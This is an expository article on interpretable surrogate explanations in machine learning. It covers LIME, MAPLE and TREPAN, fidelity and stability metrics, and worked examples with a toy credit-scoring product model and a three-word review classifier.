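# Explanations as Interpretable Surrogate Models: LIME, MAPLE and the Limits of the Definition

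## Black-box models and what there is to explain

A surrogate explanation is a simple model that people can follow and that gives nearly the same outputs as a machine-learning model they cannot follow. Researchers use surrogates to explain single predictions and the behaviour of a whole model. The standard methods, LIME (2016) and MAPLE (2018), build a linear model around the input being explained.

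People usually ask for an explanation because a decision has gone against them. Suppose a lender uses a model to score each application and approves those that score 0.5 or more. An applicant scores 0.4, the lender refuses her, and she asks why. Burkart and Huber (2020) observe in *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* that hardly anyone wants a detailed explanation of an approved loan, but a rejected applicant has an obvious use for the reasons.

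The lender could reply that she scored 0.4 and needed 0.5, but in the United States that is not enough. Under Regulation B, the federal rule on credit applications, a creditor must disclose the principal reasons for a refusal, as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) states in its official interpretation. The trade body America's Credit Unions, in *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, quotes the passage that rules out merely citing a failure to reach a qualifying score. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03: Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), the CFPB added that lenders must give specific reasons even when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. The CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025, but the regulation itself remains in place. It requires little detail, though, and a notice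 may give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence was too short.

A lender could also give the applicant the model itself. In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), however, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that merely communicating an algorithm does not amount to a concise and intelligible explanation. In that Austrian case, a mobile telephone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated the customer's credit as insufficient. The Court suggested telling the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. An explanation therefore needs to tell the applicant more than the score does, while being much shorter than the program that computed it.

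### Models, features and black boxes

In supervised machine learning, a model is a function that takes a list of numbers describing a case and returns a prediction, which is a number or a label. Each number in the list is a feature, such as the applicant's income, her debts, or the age of her oldest account. A training algorithm searches a large family of functions for one whose predictions on past cases come close to the known outcomes. Below, f is the model and x is the input, so f(x) is the applicant's score.

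f need not be hidden from the lender, since an engineer can print every number in it. But there are a great many numbers, and each one means little by itself. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the features, and a patient reader can follow one applicant from the first question to the answer. A random forest averages the answers of many such trees, and *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME, reports explaining forests of 1,000 trees. If an applicant's path through each tree had ten questions, a reader would have to check 10,000 answers and then average the trees' results, and no single answer would settle the score. In a neural network, each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up, applies a nonlinear function and passes the result to the next layer. After the first layer, the network is working on mixtures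 of income, debt and account age that nobody has a name for.

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) proposes a strict test of transparency, which a model passes if a person can take its input and parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. The forest and the network fail this test, but some credit models pass it. Lipton notes that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains its models by logistic regression and cites interpretability as a reason. Logistic regression passes a weighted sum of the features through a fixed curve.

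People use the term "black box" in different senses. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses it for functions too complicated for any human to comprehend and for functions that a company keeps secret. The documentation of Alibi, a software library of explanation methods, uses it for methods that need only a model's outputs for particular inputs, not its internals. Here a black-box model is the complex model f to be explained, treated as a function that one can query. Engineers with full access to f may still treat it this way, because a method that only queries the model works on both decision forests and neural networks. Ribeiro and colleagues call such a method model-agnostic.

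### Interpretable by design, or explained afterwards

The lender could have avoided the problem by choosing a model that people can read. In *Interpretable machine learning*, Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) distinguish this approach, which constrains the model's form from the start, from post hoc methods, which extract information about what a trained model has learned. The constraint leaves fewer functions to choose from, which can reduce accuracy. Murdoch and colleagues therefore recommend readable models where the underlying relationship is fairly simple, and post hoc methods where only a complex model predicts well enough.

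Rudin thinks that people exaggerate how much accuracy is lost by using an interpretable model. She argues that simple classifiers often do about as well as complicated ones when the data come in tables of meaningful features. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, she and her colleagues compared algorithms on a fixed dataset and found that their performance differed by at most 1%. Her best-known case is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors, but according to Rudin, a model with three rules based only on age and the number of past crimes is equally accurate. Credit records are also tables of meaningful features, so if she is right, our lender may never have needed an opaque model. Post hoc explanation is still useful where an opaque model predicts much better, as Rudin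 accepts that deep learning does on images, and where a complicated model is already in use and someone has to account for its decisions now.

Explaining a model post hoc introduces a second source of error. Murdoch and colleagues distinguish predictive accuracy, how well the model fits the world, from descriptive accuracy, how well the interpretation captures what the model has learned. A surrogate is meant to be descriptively accurate. It describes the model f, not whether the applicant would have repaid the loan.

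A good explanation can therefore describe a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out messages. For one message, the explanation gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". These words have nothing to do with religion, but "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The explanation was informative about the classifier, though not about religion, because it revealed a flaw that the accuracy figure did not show.

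### One prediction or the whole model

The applicant wants to know why she was refused, while an auditor checking the lender for discrimination would want to know how the model treats applicants in general. A local explanation describes f near one input, and a global explanation describes it over all inputs. *Model Agnostic Supervised Local Explanations* (2018), which introduced MAPLE, defines a local explanation as an interpretable function that approximates the model well in a neighbourhood of x. It describes global explanations as sets of rules that generally hold for the model, either everywhere or on a well-defined part of the input space. The paper also covers example-based explanations, which weight the training cases by their influence on the model or on a prediction. A lender using this kind of explanation would point the applicant to earlier borrowers without describing f.

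Local and global explanations can differ and both be correct. A model may rely heavily on debt for most applicants but give an applicant with no income almost the same low score however much she owes. Ribeiro and colleagues note that features important to the model overall may be unimportant near a given input, and vice versa. They add that a globally faithful explanation would also be locally faithful. This is true if the explanation is close to f everywhere, but one that is close only on average may be far from f for the applicant who asked for it.

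### From extracted trees to LIME

The idea of explaining one model by fitting another predates current methods. By the early 1990s, researchers were extracting rules from neural networks, mostly with techniques that required a special architecture or training procedure, or assumptions about the network's internal units. In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* dropped these requirements with an algorithm called TREPAN, which treats the trained network as an oracle. It submits inputs, records the class the network assigns to each, and grows a decision tree that reproduces these classifications. Craven (1996) developed the approach in his doctoral thesis.

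Ordinary tree-growing algorithms choose their last questions from very few training cases, because each question splits the cases into smaller groups. TREPAN can generate more cases and label them with the network's predictions. In the reported experiments, it used at least 1,000 cases to choose each question. To decide which node to extend next, it multiplies the estimated share of cases that reach each node by the share of those cases on which the tree and the network disagree, and picks the node with the highest product. A node that 20% of cases reach, with 10% disagreement, scores 0.02, and a node that 5% reach, with 50% disagreement, scores 0.025, so TREPAN extends the second node first. Craven and Shavlik limited every tree to 15 questions to keep it readable.

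They measured accuracy and fidelity on cases held back from training. Accuracy is the percentage of cases that a model classifies correctly, and fidelity is the percentage on which the tree and the network give the same class. They also ran C4.5, a common algorithm that grows a tree from the data without using a network.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 tree accuracy | TREPAN tree accuracy | TREPAN tree fidelity |
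|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters (DNA) | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The extracted trees beat the directly grown ones on all four tasks, although the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. They were also smaller. On protein-coding DNA, the TREPAN trees averaged 10 questions and the C4.5 trees averaged 155. In the promoter row, accuracy is higher than fidelity, meaning the tree matched the truth more often than it matched the network it was meant to describe. Even on the heart-disease data, where fidelity looks high, the tree contradicted the network on about six patients in every hundred, and it could not explain the network's answers for those patients because it gave different ones.

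LIME appeared two decades later and fits a new surrogate for each prediction instead of using one simple model for every input. Ribeiro and colleagues count TREPAN among the earlier attempts to learn an interpretable model from another model's predictions, and they object that a global approximation is hard to keep faithful around any particular case. The companion paper, *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (2016), argues that an interpretable model may be unable to approximate the black box globally, but that approximating it near one instance may be feasible. As a result, an explanation given to one applicant is not guaranteed to hold for the next.

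The term "model-based" is used in two ways in this literature. Here, a model-based explanation is one that is itself a model, like those produced by TREPAN and LIME. Murdoch and colleagues use "model-based interpretability" for models that are understandable by design, and they class LIME as post hoc because it starts from a finished model. The word "surrogate" avoids this ambiguity.

### The product model

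With a real credit model nobody can say for certain what the correct explanation of a score would be, which makes it hard to tell a good explanation from a plausible one. A toy model removes that difficulty. Let the lender's model have two features, each scaled to run from −1 to 1, and let the score be their product:

f(x1, x2) = x1 · x2

Each feature is uniformly distributed across the population and independent of the other. The refused applicant has x1 = 0.5 and x2 = 0.8, so her score is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, below the approval threshold of 0.5.

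No sensible lender would use this function, because it approves an applicant at the bottom of both scales (−0.9 and −0.9, which gives a score of 0.81) and rejects about 92 applicants in 100 overall. The function is easy to understand, but an explanation method can still treat it as a black box, sending inputs and reading scores without access to the formula. We can then check the explanation against the formula. We can work out surrogates, attributions, partial dependence curves, counterfactuals and explanations in words using this one refusal as the example.

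A product is a good test because the effect of each feature depends on the other. If the applicant raises x1 from 0.5 to 0.6, her score rises from 0.40 to 0.48. For someone with the same x1 but an x2 of −0.8, the same change lowers the score from −0.40 to −0.48. "A higher x1 helps" is therefore true for this applicant but false for the half of the population with a negative x2.

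## Defining an explanation as an interpretable surrogate

Under the surrogate definition, the lender explains the applicant's score of 0.4 by giving her a second function. *Model Agnostic Supervised Local Explanations* describes this as "an interpretable function" that approximates the model well near x. This wording leaves open which functions are interpretable, which inputs count as near, and how good the approximation has to be. A year later, two of the three researchers behind MAPLE helped restate the idea in symbols in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* (Plumb, Perer and colleagues, 2019).

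### The formal definition

Let X be the set of possible inputs and Y the set of possible outputs, so that the black-box model is a function f: X → Y. An explainer, e, takes an input x and the model f and returns a surrogate g. The surrogate must be a function g: X → Y and belong to the interpretable class G, the set of models that someone has judged simple enough to read. Because g has the same kind of input and output as f, the lender can run g on any applicant and compare the result with f's score, which is impossible with a phrase such as "length of residence".

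The neighbourhood, Nₓ, is a probability distribution over inputs, usually centred on x. It determines which altered inputs count in the comparison and how heavily. If x′ is an input drawn from Nₓ, the fidelity error is

F(f, g, Nₓ) = E[(g(x′) − f(x′))²]

where E is the average over many draws of x′. Squaring the differences keeps overestimates from cancelling underestimates. The explainer returns the surrogate with the lowest total of error and complexity:

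e(x, f) = the g in G that minimises F(f, g, Nₓ) + Ω(g)

Here Ω(g) is a penalty that grows as g becomes harder to read. It might count the features with non-zero weights in a linear model, or the levels of a decision tree. Plumb and colleagues call F "neighborhood-fidelity" and note that lower values are better. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2026) uses a less confusing name, "fidelity error".

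The objective comes from LIME, where Ribeiro and colleagues stated it more generally. They allowed any measure of unfaithfulness in place of the squared difference. They also let g use an interpretable representation, such as the presence or absence of each word, even when f takes a more complicated input. The version with g: X → Y has no separate representation and assumes that people can understand the features f takes as input.

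f does not determine G, Nₓ, the loss (here the squared difference) or Ω, so whoever builds the explainer has to choose them. Ribeiro and colleagues chose linear models and a squared error that gives less weight to inputs further from x. They made the penalty infinite for any surrogate with more than K features, and kept K constant but suggested that it could be as large as the user can handle. MAPLE learns its neighbourhood from the data with an ensemble of trees. Koriche and colleagues let the user set both the number of non-zero weights and how tightly the altered inputs cluster around x.

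In a credit decision, the lender would probably make all of these choices and the applicant would see only the result. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) recommends reporting the neighbourhood's definition and the share of test cases with an acceptable local fit.

### Checking a surrogate on new inputs

An explanation in this form can be wrong, and the fidelity error measures how wrong it is. In the product model, f(x1, x2) = x1·x2, suppose the neighbourhood adds independent noise to each of the applicant's features, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. If the noise changes her features by d1 and d2, her new score is

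(0.5 + d1)(0.8 + d2) = 0.4 + 0.8·d1 + 0.5·d2 + d1·d2

A linear function can reproduce every term except the last. The best linear surrogate is therefore

g(x1, x2) = 0.8·x1 + 0.5·x2 − 0.4

The surrogate's score differs from the model's by d1·d2, so its mean squared error is 0.1² × 0.1² = 0.0001. If the applicant asks what would happen with features of 0.6 and 0.9, the surrogate gives 0.53 and the model gives 0.54, both above the approval threshold of 0.5.

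The lender can repeat this check as often as it likes. It may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, but it can get the model's score for an invented applicant immediately. Li, Nagarajan and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability* that an explainer sampling from a known distribution around x can draw unlimited data and use the model to label it. With a large enough sample, its surrogate should fit unseen neighbours about as well as the sampled ones.

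MAPLE lacks this guarantee because it reweights the same finite set of cases for every input it explains, and a surrogate can fit the peculiarities of that set. Li and colleagues tested explainers of this type on neural networks trained on several regression datasets. They fitted linear explanations to half of the held-out cases and measured the error on the other half. They used a mirrored form of the fidelity error, which measures how well surrogates fitted at nearby inputs predict the model's output for a real case. The error was higher on the new cases, and on most datasets the gap shrank as the neighbourhoods widened. An error measured on the cases used to fit g can therefore understate the error on new cases.

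Measuring the error also lets researchers compare two methods on the same model. *Model Agnostic Supervised Local Explanations* did this for LIME and MAPLE on eight datasets, using a support vector regression model as f. It rescaled every variable to a variance of one and made five altered inputs from each test case by adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. On the housing data, the root-mean-square error was 0.366 for LIME and 0.206 for MAPLE. MAPLE had the lower error on every dataset except one on crime, where the difference was not statistically significant. In a larger neighbourhood, with noise of 0.25, LIME did significantly better on the three datasets with the most features.

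Researchers report this error on different scales. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) computes it over 50,000 generated inputs and takes the square root. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) uses R², the proportion of variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate accounts for. For the linear surrogate above, the root-mean-square error is 0.01 and R² is about 0.99. R² is easier to compare across models because it does not depend on the units of the score. If the lender multiplied every score by 100, the fidelity error would be 10,000 times larger, although the explanation would be no worse.

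All of these checks require access to f, which the applicant does not have. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee, 2024) studies auditors who see only a model's decisions and the explanations issued with them, and who pool these to look for inconsistencies. It proves that they may need a prohibitively large number of queries, especially when the model has many features. The lender can easily measure the error of its explanations, but an outsider may be unable to tell whether the lender made them up.

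### The constant surrogate

A simpler test would compare g and f only at x, where the difference between them is the point error. *Model Agnostic Supervised Local Explanations* describes a test of this kind as the standard way to evaluate explanations at the time. For each x, its counterexample uses the linear function with a weight of zero on every feature and an intercept of f(x). For our applicant, this function is the constant 0.4. It has no point error, but she learns only her score from it.

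The constant surrogate captures none of the change that the noise causes in the score, so its fidelity error is 0.8² × 0.01 + 0.5² × 0.01 + 0.0001 = 0.0090, which is 90 times that of the linear surrogate. The table adds two more surrogates that agree with the model at x.

| Surrogate | Point error | Fidelity error | Output at (0.6, 0.9), where f = 0.54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8·x1 + 0.5·x2 − 0.4 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.53 |
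| 0.8·x1 | 0 | 0.0026 | 0.48 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.0090 | 0.40 |
| −0.8·x1 − 0.5·x2 + 1.2 | 0 | 0.0357 | 0.27 |

The surrogate in the bottom row has both signs wrong. An applicant who relied on it would try to lower both features, and her score would fall. The surrogate still has zero point error, because for any weights we can choose an intercept that makes its output 0.4 at x. Point error therefore cannot define explanation, because it does not constrain the weights, which the applicant would read to find out why she was refused.

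The squared point error is the fidelity error for a neighbourhood that contains only x. Li and colleagues remark that finding a surrogate with no error is trivial for such a neighbourhood. The two measures can also differ for surrogates not designed as counterexamples. When Plumb and colleagues used MAPLE to explain ordinary neural networks trained on a dataset about communities, the average squared error was 0.16 at the point and 0.31 over the neighbourhood.

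*Model Agnostic Supervised Local Explanations* replaces the pointwise test with what it calls the causal local explanation metric:

E[loss(expₓ(x′), pred(x′))]

In this notation, pred is the model f and expₓ is the surrogate fitted at x. The average is over inputs x and altered inputs x′ drawn around each of them. With squared loss, this is the fidelity error averaged over all the inputs to be explained. This error can be arbitrarily large for the constant surrogate. If the lender's model returned 10·x1·x2, the constant would still have no point error, but its fidelity error would be 0.90.

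The word "causal" refers to how the model's output responds to its inputs. The lender can change one input, hold everything else fixed and observe how f's output changes, but this does not show what causes people to repay their loans. A surrogate can also follow f closely and still miss what makes f a good predictor. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) found surrogates that closely matched a neural network but in several cases predicted the data less well than linear models trained directly on the data.

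Point error may still be useful as an extra requirement. If a surrogate returned 0.52 for the applicant's own features, the lender would be explaining an approval that she never received. Koriche and colleagues report that LIME systematically fails to reproduce f(x) at x. Their method searches for a surrogate with low fidelity error among those with zero point error and a limited number of non-zero weights. One of their algorithms starts from the constant surrogate, which meets both conditions, and improves on it step by step. LIME sometimes reaches a lower fidelity error because it searches a larger set of functions.

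They also argue that fidelity error is a proxy for relevance error, which users care about more. Relevance error measures how far the model's outputs differ from f(x) on altered inputs to which the surrogate gives the same output as it gives x. In their example, the explanation of an approved loan cites the applicant's income and her ratio of debt to income. A relevance error of 0.02 would mean that 2% of applicants who match her on both conditions get a different decision. Relevance error is hard to minimise directly, but for yes-or-no features and neighbourhoods of a particular form, they prove that it is at most (1 + e^(−σ))^k times the fidelity error, where k is the permitted number of non-zero weights and σ is larger for tighter neighbourhoods. With k = 2 and σ = 1, the factor is about 1.9.

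A large enough complexity penalty can make the constant surrogate optimal, even though the definition also minimises fidelity error. Suppose Ω adds a fixed penalty for each non-zero weight. With a penalty of 0.001, the best surrogate for our applicant uses both features, with a total of 0.0001 + 0.002 = 0.0021. At 0.004, the best is 0.8·x1, with a total of 0.0066. At 0.007, the constant is best, with a total of 0.0090, because adding even one feature increases the penalty by more than it reduces the error. The lender would then have followed the definition exactly and told the applicant nothing. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating how faithful the explanation is and showing the estimate to the user, which would at least reveal the problem.

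### Stability

Fidelity error judges one explanation at a time. Two applicants with almost identical records could each receive a surrogate with a low error and still be given quite different reasons. Plumb and colleagues therefore use a second measure, which they take from earlier work by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola:

S(f, e, Nₓ) = E[‖e(x, f) − e(x′, f)‖²]

The stability metric compares the explanations at x and at a nearby input x′. For linear surrogates, it is the sum of squared differences between their weights, averaged over many draws of x′. A lower value means a more stable explanation.

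In the product model, the best linear surrogate at any input has a weight on x1 equal to that input's x2, and a weight on x2 equal to its x1. Noise in the features therefore changes the weights by the same amount, and S = 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. This variation reflects the model, in which the effect of x1 depends on x2, rather than a fault in the explainer. The constant surrogate has zero weights everywhere, so its S is 0, the best possible value, if S compares only the weights. Stability can therefore supplement fidelity error but not replace it.

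Stability also has a second meaning. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* measures it by explaining the same input repeatedly with new random samples, and calls the similarity between explanations of neighbouring inputs "regularity". An explainer that depends on random sampling could give one applicant different reasons on Monday and Tuesday, even if neither she nor the model had changed. The formula above does not separate this variation from the variation caused by moving to a different input.

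Plumb and colleagues regard fidelity and stability as indirect measures of whether an explanation is useful, and they tested this with people. They trained neural networks with an added penalty that made the networks easier to approximate locally, which improved both measures on housing data. They then asked 60 participants to raise a predicted house price by a fixed amount, changing one feature at a time and seeing a new explanation after each change. The 54 participants kept in the analysis needed an average of 8.00 changes with the specially trained network and 11.45 with an ordinary one. Twenty-eight found the explanations of the specially trained network more useful, 11 preferred those of the ordinary network, and 15 had no preference.

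This is good evidence that the measures matter to someone who wants to change a prediction. But the task suits the measures well, because success depends on knowing how the output responds to small changes, which is what fidelity error measures. The task does not test whether the explanations would help an applicant judge whether her refusal was fair. It also does not show how much of the benefit came from lower error and how much from greater stability.

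### What the definition was meant to cover

*Model Agnostic Supervised Local Explanations* applies its definition only to local explanations, which describe how the prediction would change if the input changed slightly. It treats example-based and global explanations as separate types. MAPLE gives every training case a weight, so it can supply examples as well as surrogates. Li and colleagues also limit their claim, calling local approximation "one common and flexible approach".

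Ribeiro and colleagues define explanations less consistently. They first describe explaining a prediction as presenting "textual or visual artifacts" that help people understand how the parts of an input relate to the prediction, which a well-chosen sentence could do. They later define an explanation mathematically as a model g in G, without limiting this definition to one type of explanation. Lundberg and Lee, who proposed a widely used attribution method in 2017, call such a surrogate an "explanation model".

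Plumb and colleagues further restrict the definition to what they call semantic features, whose values people can reason about, such as a person's income or the concentration of a chemical. People can understand what it means to earn slightly more, but not what it means for one pixel in a photograph to be slightly brighter, so they conclude that fidelity is not an appropriate metric for inputs like pixels. LIME avoids this problem by describing an image as a set of patches, each either present or greyed out, so that people can recognise the surrogate's inputs.

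For raw pixels, Plumb and colleagues use a list of numbers, or map, that shows how strongly each pixel influences the prediction. The list is not a function from images to predictions, so it has no fidelity error, and they judge it mainly by the stability metric S. In a test on handwritten digits, they trained a network to keep its output steady under small changes to the image. This reduced S from 6.94 to 0.0008 while accuracy stayed at 99%, and they thought the resulting maps looked much better. But an explainer that returned the same map for every image would score a perfect 0, so a low S cannot show that the maps are correct. They add that one could also make such lists for features like income and debt, but that lists and surrogates are used to answer different questions.

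## How LIME and MAPLE build a surrogate

LIME and MAPLE both fit a weighted sum of features to the outputs of the black-box model f near x. LIME generates new inputs around x and queries f on each. MAPLE uses cases the lender already has and trains a random forest to determine which of them count as near.

### LIME, step by step

LIME first converts the input to an interpretable representation, a list of ones and zeros with one entry for each distinct word of a text or each patch of an image. A 1 means the word or patch is present, so the input being explained is represented by all ones.

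LIME then makes altered lists by changing some of the ones to zeros. It randomly picks how many to change, and then which. Each altered list z′ corresponds to an input z that f can score, such as the original text with some words deleted, and LIME records f(z).

An altered text that has lost most of its words says little about the original, so LIME gives it less weight. The weight comes from an exponential kernel:

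πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

D is a measure of distance and σ is the kernel width. An input at distance zero has a weight of 1, and the weight falls towards 0 as the distance grows. When σ is small, the weight falls quickly, so only close neighbours have much weight.

The surrogate g is the weighted sum of the ones and zeros that minimises

Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

with no more than K non-zero weights. Checking every possible set of K features would take too long. LIME therefore selects K features with the lasso, a form of regression that sets many weights to exactly zero, and then refits those K by ordinary weighted least squares.

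LIME's running time depends on the number of queries and the speed of f, not on the size of the training data. Ribeiro and colleagues report that a laptop using 5,000 samples took under 3 seconds to explain a prediction by a forest of 1,000 trees, and that explaining a prediction by an image network took about 10 minutes. They also point out that the representation limits what LIME can find. If a model labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro", switching patches off will not reveal this, because the tone is not in any one patch.

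### A three-word review

Suppose a classifier estimates the probability that a restaurant review is favourable, and it gives the review "food not good" a probability of 0.2. The word "food" has no effect on the estimate, and "good" raises it unless "not" is also present.

With three words, LIME can produce seven altered reviews. In *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, Mardaoui and Garreau (2020) work out the weight that LIME's software gives each of them. It depends only on the share of words deleted. If s of d distinct words are missing, the weight is

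exp(−(1 − √(1 − s/d))² / 2ν²)

where ν is the kernel width, 0.25 by default, and 2ν² takes the place of σ² in the formula above.

| Altered review | Words deleted | Output of f | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| not good | 1 | 0.2 | 0.76 |
| food good | 1 | 0.9 | 0.76 |
| food not | 1 | 0.3 | 0.76 |
| good | 2 | 0.9 | 0.24 |
| not | 2 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| food | 2 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| (empty) | 3 | 0.5 | 0.0003 |

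In a large sample the six non-empty reviews turn up about equally often, and the empty one has almost no influence. A weighted regression on all three words gives

g = 0.667 + 0.087·food − 0.494·not + 0.106·good

If the user asks for two words, the lasso keeps "not" and "good", and the refitted surrogate is

g = 0.779 − 0.546·not + 0.054·good

The explanation correctly shows that "not" lowers the score a lot, but it is misleading about "good". Deleting "good" from the customer's review raises the classifier's output from 0.2 to 0.3, while the surrogate predicts a fall from 0.29 to 0.23. In this classifier, "good" adds 0.4 when "not" is absent and subtracts 0.1 when "not" is present. A weighted sum can give "good" only one weight, so LIME's weight is a compromise between these two effects.

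The three-word fit also gives "food" a weight of 0.087, although the classifier ignores it. This happens because the review is so short. Mardaoui and Garreau show that, for models built from the presence or absence of words, the weight on an irrelevant word shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/d when the kernel is wide. In a review of several dozen words, it would be close to zero.

### Tests on models with known features

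Ribeiro and colleagues first tested LIME on models that people can read, so that they could check its explanations. Using 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews, they trained logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words for any one review. They then used LIME to pick ten words per review. On average, these included over 90% of the words the model had used, for both kinds of model on both datasets.

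A simpler method, which deletes the most influential word, then the next, and so on, did much worse than LIME on the decision trees. Deleting a single word often leaves a tree's answer unchanged, so the method gets no signal. LIME deletes many words at once, so it can detect effects that appear only when several words are deleted together.

However, recovering the right words is a fairly weak requirement. In the three-word example, LIME finds both words that the classifier uses, which is perfect recall, but its explanation still misleads the customer about one of them.

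They also tested the weights in another simulation. They marked a random quarter of the words as untrustworthy and checked whether deleting those words changed the classifier's prediction. A simulated user made the same check using only the surrogate. LIME's surrogates gave the right answer more reliably than three other methods, for every classifier tested and on both datasets.

They also simulated a user choosing between two models. They added ten artificial words that correlated with one class in the training and validation data but not in the test data. They trained pairs of random forests whose accuracy differed by at most 0.1% on the validation data but by at least 5% on the test data. The simulated user distrusted any artificial word that appeared in an explanation and chose the forest that relied less on such words. LIME led the user to the better forest more often than the word-by-word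 method did.

The result also depended on which reviews the user saw. LIME's companion procedure, submodular pick, chooses a small set of cases for a person to inspect. It scores each feature by its weight across all the explanations, then repeatedly adds the case that covers the most important features not yet covered. When the user saw only a few reviews, submodular pick worked much better than choosing them at random. Ribeiro and colleagues then repeated the comparison with people.

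Mardaoui and Garreau later proved how LIME behaves on some simple models. One example is a tree that returns 1 if a review contains "food", or both "about" and "everything". LIME gives these three words large weights and the rest weights near zero. The largest weight goes to "food", which is at the root of the tree. For a linear model, LIME's weight on a word is about 1.36 times the model's coefficient times the word's value in the text. That value is higher for words that are frequent in the review and rare elsewhere. Mardaoui and Garreau also prove that the explanation of a sum of models is the sum of their explanations, so a random forest's explanation is the average of its trees' explanations, apart from sampling noise.

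### Numbers, bins and the kernel width

For tabular data, such as a credit application, LIME divides each feature's range into bins, by default the quartiles of the training data. It sets a feature's entry to 1 if the altered case falls into the same bin as x for that feature. The explanation is then about statements such as "x1 is in the top quarter".

In the product model, the bins of each feature meet at −0.5, 0 and 0.5, and both of the applicant's values, 0.5 and 0.8, belong to the top quarter. LIME picks a bin for each feature at random and then a value inside it. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* gives the default kernel width as ¾√n for n features, which is 1.06 here, and the software measures distance between the lists of ones and zeros. If values are evenly spread within each bin, then with unlimited samples the surrogate is

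g = −0.05 + 0.09·(x1 in top quarter) + 0.09·(x2 in top quarter)

For the applicant this comes to 0.13, but her score is 0.4. The weights are also far too small. For someone with an x2 of 0.8, moving x1 from the lower three quarters into the top quarter raises the score by 0.8 on average. LIME gives 0.09 because, even after weighting, most of its altered applicants have an x2 outside the top quarter, where a high x1 often lowers the score. An applicant with features of 0.9 and 0.9, whom the lender approves with a score of 0.81, would get the same explanation because her features fall in the same bins.

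Both weights rise towards 0.75 as the kernel narrows and fall towards 0 as it widens, so the lender could defend almost any value in between as the output of LIME. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* remarks that the default width is too large to count as local.

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, analysed a version of tabular LIME in which the kernel uses the distance between the actual inputs. They worked out the surrogate's weights exactly for a linear f. If f has a coefficient aⱼ on feature j, their formula amounts to

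weight on j = aⱼ × (average of xⱼ inside the bin − average of xⱼ outside it)

where both averages are over LIME's weighted samples. Much of this is reassuring. A feature that f ignores has a coefficient of zero, so it gets a weight of zero, and with enough samples repeated runs settle on the same numbers.

The difference between the two averages can also be zero, in which case LIME gives a weight of zero to a feature that matters. Suppose f = 10x, where x has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the data, and the case to explain is at x = 0.5, which falls in the bin from 0 to 0.67. With a kernel width of 1, the surrogate's weight is 1.3. With a width of about 0.69, the weighted samples are centred on the middle of the bin, so the averages inside and outside are equal and the weight is 0. With a width of 0.5, the weight is −1.1, because most of the weighted samples outside the bin now lie above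 it. The negative weight correctly describes the bin, but a reader would probably take it to mean that a higher x lowers the output.

Garreau and von Luxburg showed this in an experiment with ten features and f = 10x1 − 10x2. At a width of 1, LIME gave weights of about 11.4 and −4.1, although the two features have equally strong effects. At a width of 0.53, the second feature disappeared from the explanation while the first kept its weight. They conclude that users should not read too much into the size of the weights. They also show that the surrogate's output at x generally differs from f(x), however many samples LIME draws.

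*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) extends the analysis to a version of LIME close to the default software, and again shows that a weight can be zero at certain widths. Text explanations also depend on the width. For one review, Mardaoui and Garreau found that the word "came" had a negative weight at a width of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the width.

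### Why repeated runs differ

LIME draws new random samples each time it runs, so the regression weights vary slightly from run to run. Selecting features can make this small variation visible. In the three-word review, "good" ranks second, narrowly ahead of "food", and chance could reverse the order in a small sample. The customer would then get a different explanation of the same score.

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, measured how often this happens. They generated data with eight features, using a decision tree to divide the cases into six groups. In each group, a different set of three features determined the class. They trained a random forest on the data and ran LIME 100 times on one case from each group, recording the top three features each time.

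The selected features varied between runs. In several groups, LIME also tended to select the features that the tree used to separate the groups, and missed those that mattered within the group. In one case, LIME selected the locally important features after the spread of the samples was reduced to a tenth. More samples would not have fixed the problem, because LIME was sampling too large a region and its selections for that region were already fairly consistent.

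Some explanations were stable. In tests on newsgroup messages about electronics and cryptography, LIME returned the same sensible words, including "crypto", in every run for one message, but uninformative words for another. It was also consistent over 50 runs on a forest trained to imitate the COMPAS risk score. Zhang and colleagues treat that consistency as a reason to trust the explanation, but a surrogate can give the same wrong explanation in every run.

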